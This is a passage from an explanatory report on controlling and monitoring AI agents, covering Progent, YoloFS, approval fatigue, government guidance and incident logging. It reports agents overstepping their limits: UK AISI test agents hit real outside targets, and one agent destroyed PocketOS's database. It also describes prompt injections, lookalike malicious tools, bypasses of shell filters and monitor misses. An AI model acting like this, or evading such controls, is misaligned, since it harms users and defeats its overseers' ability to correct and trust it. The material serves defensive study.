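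Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant that does many kinds of task. Sending email is necessary for one request and dangerous for the next. Permissions that the developer sets once have to cover every task, so they will be too broad for most of them.

### Progent: privilege rules that change with the task

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) proposes software that intercepts every tool call an agent makes and checks it against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to a user called Alice. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it and tells the agent to find another way to finish the task.

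A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The rules may need to change as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read messages and to post. One of the messages contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker.

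Both requests for wider permissions come from emails, and the model that writes the rules could fall for the malicious one. Progent therefore doesn't let that model widen permissions by itself. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow, and *A(P′)* is the set that the proposed rules would allow, Progent applies the change automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

A change to the rules takes effect at once if every call that the new rules allow was already allowed. A solver, a conventional program that checks logical formulas, makes this comparison without a language model. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting that the user has chosen. For example, limiting Slack messages to Alice takes effect at once because it only narrows the rules, whereas adding permission to send email would need approval.

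Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

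Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later changes. This suggests that many requests contain enough information to rule out most dangerous calls from the start. Only 6% of rule changes widened permissions and so needed approval, but the share of tasks that would interrupt a user could be higher because one task can involve several changes.

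The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but Progent also helped a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of the injections without Progent and 0.5% with it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the right tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

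Progent can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. For example, a web page could persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. Progent also doesn't check the agent's answers. *AgentDojo* and ASB mostly use tools with well-defined inputs, which suit rules like Progent's. A shell is harder to control. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. A filter might block the usual command for deleting a file but allow a short Python program that deletes it.

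A later analysis, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), raises two further concerns. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when writing them. Malicious content in a tool's result might also cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step guards against this only if whoever approves the change recognises the danger. The paper analyses the design without testing it, so it doesn't estimate how often either problem would occur.

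### YoloFS: letting the agent act, then undoing the damage

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to control what happens to files, regardless of which command affects them. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. Snapshots record the state after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier state. Because undoing changes can't reverse a leak, permission rules can also block access to a file or ask the user first.

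Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious software package. The package tries to read the user's login key and changes several files. YoloFS blocks the read and asks the user about that file. After the build command finishes, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. The agent can then restore the snapshot from before the command and try a different package. Only the user can make the changes permanent.

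In one test, Claude Code carried out 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect, such as a code-formatting command that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user before running the command. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any.

In the other three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them as normal. For example, an installation script replaced the user's settings, and the agent considered this safe. The original files were still intact, so the user could reject the changes. But the test did not include real users, and one who trusted the agent's description might have accepted the changes. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were probably easier to spot than in a large project.

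YoloFS also reduced how often Claude Code interrupted the user during routine work. On 112 tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, the average fell from 0.9 interruptions per task to 0.4. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex completed all the tasks and also averaged 0.4 interruptions per task, so YoloFS is not the only way to keep interruptions low.

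A program simulated the user in this test and allowed every request, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions. The count also leaves out the review of staged changes at the end of a session, which would be quick after a single file operation but could take a long time after a day's work. YoloFS protects only files on the computer where it runs, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on Railway's servers.

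### What approvals and sandboxes cost

Frequent requests for approval tire users, who may then stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests. Most of these interruptions therefore change nothing, which gives users a reason to turn them off. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a careful user would accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

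Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which draws on Anthropic's research, reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit them as they get to know the product.

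Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same research. These users seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision, which may be a sensible use of their attention. General supervision works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it offers little protection against a single command that deletes a database in seconds.

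Even attentive users may not know what they are approving. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the approval request did not give enough information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. More requests of this kind would tire the user further without making the agent much safer.

Claude Code's automatic mode replaces most approval requests with a second model, called a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the content the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. If it blocks a call, the agent has to look for a safer method. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and the user has to decide.

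In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off approval, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

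Sandboxes avoid many approval requests, but they also block legitimate work. Sandboxes that didn't suit the task played a part in 41 of the 290 reports, and some stopped agents from running tests or building a project. Many products then offer to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users may turn the sandbox off. Anthropic adds that developers have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that a task needing network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox with a few well-chosen exceptions may therefore protect users better than a stricter one they disable.

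### The Five Eyes and Singapore guidance

Government guidance broadly accepts the case for limits outside the model, but differs on which tasks agents should do at all. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

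For agents that organisations do use, the agencies recommend:

- a separate identity for each agent, with credentials that expire when the job is finished
- a fresh check of permissions for every request
- a ban on agents changing their own permissions
- human approval for actions where a mistake would be costly, such as deleting critical records or resetting a system.

The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it. These approvals can also keep an agent with a low-risk job from taking on riskier work. The agencies prioritize the ability to contain and reverse damage over efficiency until security practices for agents mature.

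Singapore's framework is more open to demanding uses. IMDA launched it in January 2026, and the latest version, 1.5, is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June. Under the framework, organisations should judge each use by factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data, its ability to make changes, whether its actions can be reversed, and how autonomous it is. They should then limit the agent's tools and permissions and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Permissions should normally last only a limited time or a single session, and agents should not be able to pass them on.

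The Five Eyes advice would normally rule out an agent that makes purchases, because payments are not low-risk. Under Singapore's framework, a company could let an agent make small payments and require approval above a set amount. The Five Eyes approach is safer if companies tend to underestimate risks or fail to maintain their controls. Singapore's is more useful to companies that have already decided to use agents for such work, but it relies more on their judgment.

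Singapore's framework also covers reviewer fatigue in more detail. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It reserves human approval mainly for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and recommends short requests that make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, a company can require reviewers to give a written reason for their decision. It can also monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading the requests.

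Neither document is binding. The Five Eyes agencies describe their recommendations as general guidance, not legal advice. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects compliance demands to grow, and its client note *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic* (2026) advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risks. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

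## What should be recorded and watched when agents act?

An organisation that has to answer for its agents must be able to find out what they did. Access control determines whether an agent may take an action, but it can't show whether the action made sense. Monitoring addresses this by recording and checking what agents do with their permissions.

### What monitoring adds to access control

An agent can misuse a permission that somebody deliberately gave it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access for a test of their hacking ability, because a real attacker would have it too. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real targets outside the test. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests,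 then tightened internet access and added monitoring of tests as they run. Tighter access alone would not be enough, because an agent can misuse whatever access the test still requires.

A payroll agent may need permission to open any employee's file, because any employee might ask it a question. A permission check that lets the agent open one file to answer a question would also let it open all 800 employees' files in one night. Detecting the bulk access would require monitoring the pattern of files the agent opens.

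Monitoring also helps people discover mistakes sooner. The ARC register lists delayed failure detection (RISK-017), and Khoo and colleagues note that the longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more damage it does and the harder it is to repair. If an agent's pricing mistake affects 30 invoices a day, a nightly check leaves about 30 to correct, but if nobody notices for three months, there are about 2,700.

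Third, records help people find the cause of an incident afterwards. ARC's next entry, RISK-018, covers failures that nobody can audit because there are no decision traces, meaning records of the steps and circumstances behind an action. At PocketOS, such a record would have settled the dispute over how the agent got its token.

Both risks are part of ARC's baseline, so they apply to every agent. The register's controls include collecting monitoring data in one system, describing each operation the same way everywhere, and reviewing logs regularly. Khoo and colleagues class all three as fundamental requirements.

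### What the agent said, what it called and what changed

A log can record what the agent said, which tools it called, or what changed as a result. These records can disagree. When an agent deletes data, for example, what it said and the tools it called may not match what was deleted, so the log also needs to record what changed.

A shop asks its agent to delete the accounts that staff created for testing. The agent reports in its final message that it has removed the test accounts. The log of tool calls contains a command to delete every account with "test" in the name, and the database's reply that it deleted 43 accounts. Three of those accounts belonged to customers with the surname Testa, and the database automatically deleted their 19 orders as well. Nothing looks wrong in either record, and the orders don't appear in the message or the command.

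Running the same search again would not reveal the mistake, because the matching accounts are gone. With a record of the change and a copy of each deleted entry, staff can see which customers are missing and restore them without undoing the rest of the day's work. Similarly, the agent's command at PocketOS named one storage volume but also destroyed the backups on it.

The harness can usually record the agent's messages and tool calls. Records of what those calls changed often have to come from the database or other system that was changed, because the harness receives only what the tool returns. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Doing this is harder when another company runs the tool.

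Logs can also be hard to interpret when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that a log may show only that the agent clicked on a certain part of a page, while an investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. They consider translating the first kind of record into the second an open research problem.

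### The fields of a useful record

The table lists six fields that would let someone investigate the shop's deletion.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the shop's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions in force | Who acted, on whose behalf, and what could they change? | The shop's agent, for a named employee, with a login that can delete any account |
| Inputs read | What led to the action, and did an outsider write any of it? | The employee's request and the list of accounts |
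| Tool and arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | Deletion of every account with "test" in the name |
| Resulting change | What is different now? | 43 accounts and 19 orders deleted, with a copy of each |
| Approval | Who agreed, and what did they see? | The employee approved "delete test accounts" without seeing a list |
| Recovery | Can anyone undo the change, and has anyone done so? | Staff restored three accounts and 19 orders from the copies |

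The log has to record the permissions the agent had when it acted, because an administrator may change them as soon as something goes wrong. It should also show whether the agent was using the employee's permissions or its own. If the employee could not have deleted those accounts directly, the shop has a confused-deputy problem, in which the agent uses its own permissions to do something the employee isn't allowed to do, in addition to the problem of a careless search. Public incident records rarely include this information.

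Inputs can also disappear, because a web page may change or an agent may overwrite its own memory. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording the version of each outside source, or a full copy of any source that has no version number or that the agent can edit. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

### Sorting the causes

Even a complete record doesn't say which cause to fix. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for working this out, based partly on aviation, where investigators look beyond a pilot's last mistake to supervision and the airline's organisation. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

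- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and harness.
- Contextual factors depend on the situation, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or carried out. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

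The shop's deletion could have a cause in every group. The agent treated a surname as a label, the employee didn't say which accounts were for testing, and the harness allowed a bulk deletion without showing anyone a list of the accounts. A clearer request would have prevented this mistake, but a change to the harness could protect every shop that uses the product. Some causes fit more than one group, which Ezell and colleagues accept because they want the groups to help people find remedies.

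They also applied the framework to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, but could not tell from public information whether the model mistook the attacker's hidden text for a trusted request or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defences. Even then, the written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

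Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what goes into an incident report from what developers keep. The report would include the exact model and system version, the tools involved and what they could do, and redacted logs. Developers would keep, and give investigators on request, the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes to the system, and details of each tool's use, including how the agent got access.

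How long developers keep logs matters as much as what the logs contain. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and under agreements with some approved customers it stored nothing by default. If a company discovered a wrong price after three months, the developer might have no copy of the log. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem.

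### A proposal for reporting security incidents

The September 2026 proposal by Pustozerova and colleagues draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It covers attacks on agents, whereas Ezell and colleagues concentrated on other incidents. An attack may begin in one agent's memory and cause damage through another agent's tools. The proposal therefore adds records of everything an agent reads from and writes to memory, the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, and all messages between agents.

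Its most useful idea is to record both what the design allowed and what happened. A report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with the exact inputs and responses. It would also record how much autonomy the agent could have and how much it had at the time, because a product that can run unattended may have been waiting for approval. If an agent with 20 tools needed only three, the other 17 are candidates for removal. Pustozerova and colleagues compare such agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

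They would have developers log far more than they disclose. Public reports would use broad categories instead of narrative, so that readers could not easily identify the organisation or people involved. Limiting public detail would also protect victims from an attacker who causes an incident to force confidential information into a report. A court or an investigator trying to reproduce the incident might get more detail. They point to European aviation rules as a model, which require reports but remove identifying details and avoid punishing the people who report.

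The proposal is preliminary. Pustozerova and colleagues have not decided which fields should be mandatory, and they present no trial of the scheme on a real incident. The proposed fields include the authentication tokens an agent used, but a log containing working tokens would be a valuable target for thieves. Recording an identifier for each token instead would show which one the agent used without storing the token itself.

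The EU's AI Act requires less. It provides for logging by high-risk AI systems and for keeping the logs for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents would cover a vulnerability like EchoLeak only if the vulnerability led to a kind of harm the Act lists.

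### Watching the tools that developers publish

Authorities usually can't see a company's logs, but they can see which tools developers make public. Stein tested monitoring these public tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, part of a collaboration between UK AISI and the Bank of England. One concern was that agents would make more cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and get less oversight than ordinary payments.

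A language model used the descriptions of published MCP servers to rate each one on a five-step scale. From lowest to highest, the steps were having no payment functions, only displaying payment information, creating a payment request, paying through a service such as PayPal, and making payments directly. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of the ratings.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. This suggests that payment servers grew at about the same rate as agent tools overall, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The count of payment servers may also include some that can't make payments, because Stein's text describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools.

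The method's main advantage is speed. A server connecting agents to a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. Coinbase's website did not announce a wallet for agents until the middle of the year, and surveys of regulated companies had not yet recorded such wallets when Stein compared the methods.

Published tools don't show whether any agent made a payment, or how large it was. An agent with a browser can pay on an ordinary website without a special payment tool. Stein therefore recommends tracking published tools as an early scan, to help authorities decide whom to interview and which usage data to request. Those data could show what share of all transactions agents make, and whether many agents act in the same way at once. This method would stop working if agents began writing their own tools as they needed them.

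### What monitoring cannot do

A log detailed enough to explain a failure can also harm privacy. It may contain users' requests, the emails an agent read and, in the shop's case, copies of deleted accounts. If a customer had asked the shop to erase her data, the log would still hold it. The shop could limit the problem by restricting access to the copies and deleting them after a few weeks, but any mistake it discovered after that would be harder to repair.

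An alert can also come too late, as it probably would have during PocketOS's nine-second deletion. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review. For an irreversible action, the safeguard or review has to happen before the harness carries out the call, which makes it a form of approval.

The other difficulty is the number of actions. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the company would need about 35 full-time reviewers. An automatic monitor reduces the work but creates false alarms. Suppose ten of the 100,000 calls are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,000 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in 100 would be real. They might soon stop checking alerts carefully, as tired users do with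 approval requests.

A company can reduce the amount staff must review by alerting them only to changes that would do serious harm if missed, such as bulk deletions, and checking a sample of the rest. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor were weakening. A database's record of changes depends less on those properties, because the database produces it regardless of what the model writes about its work.
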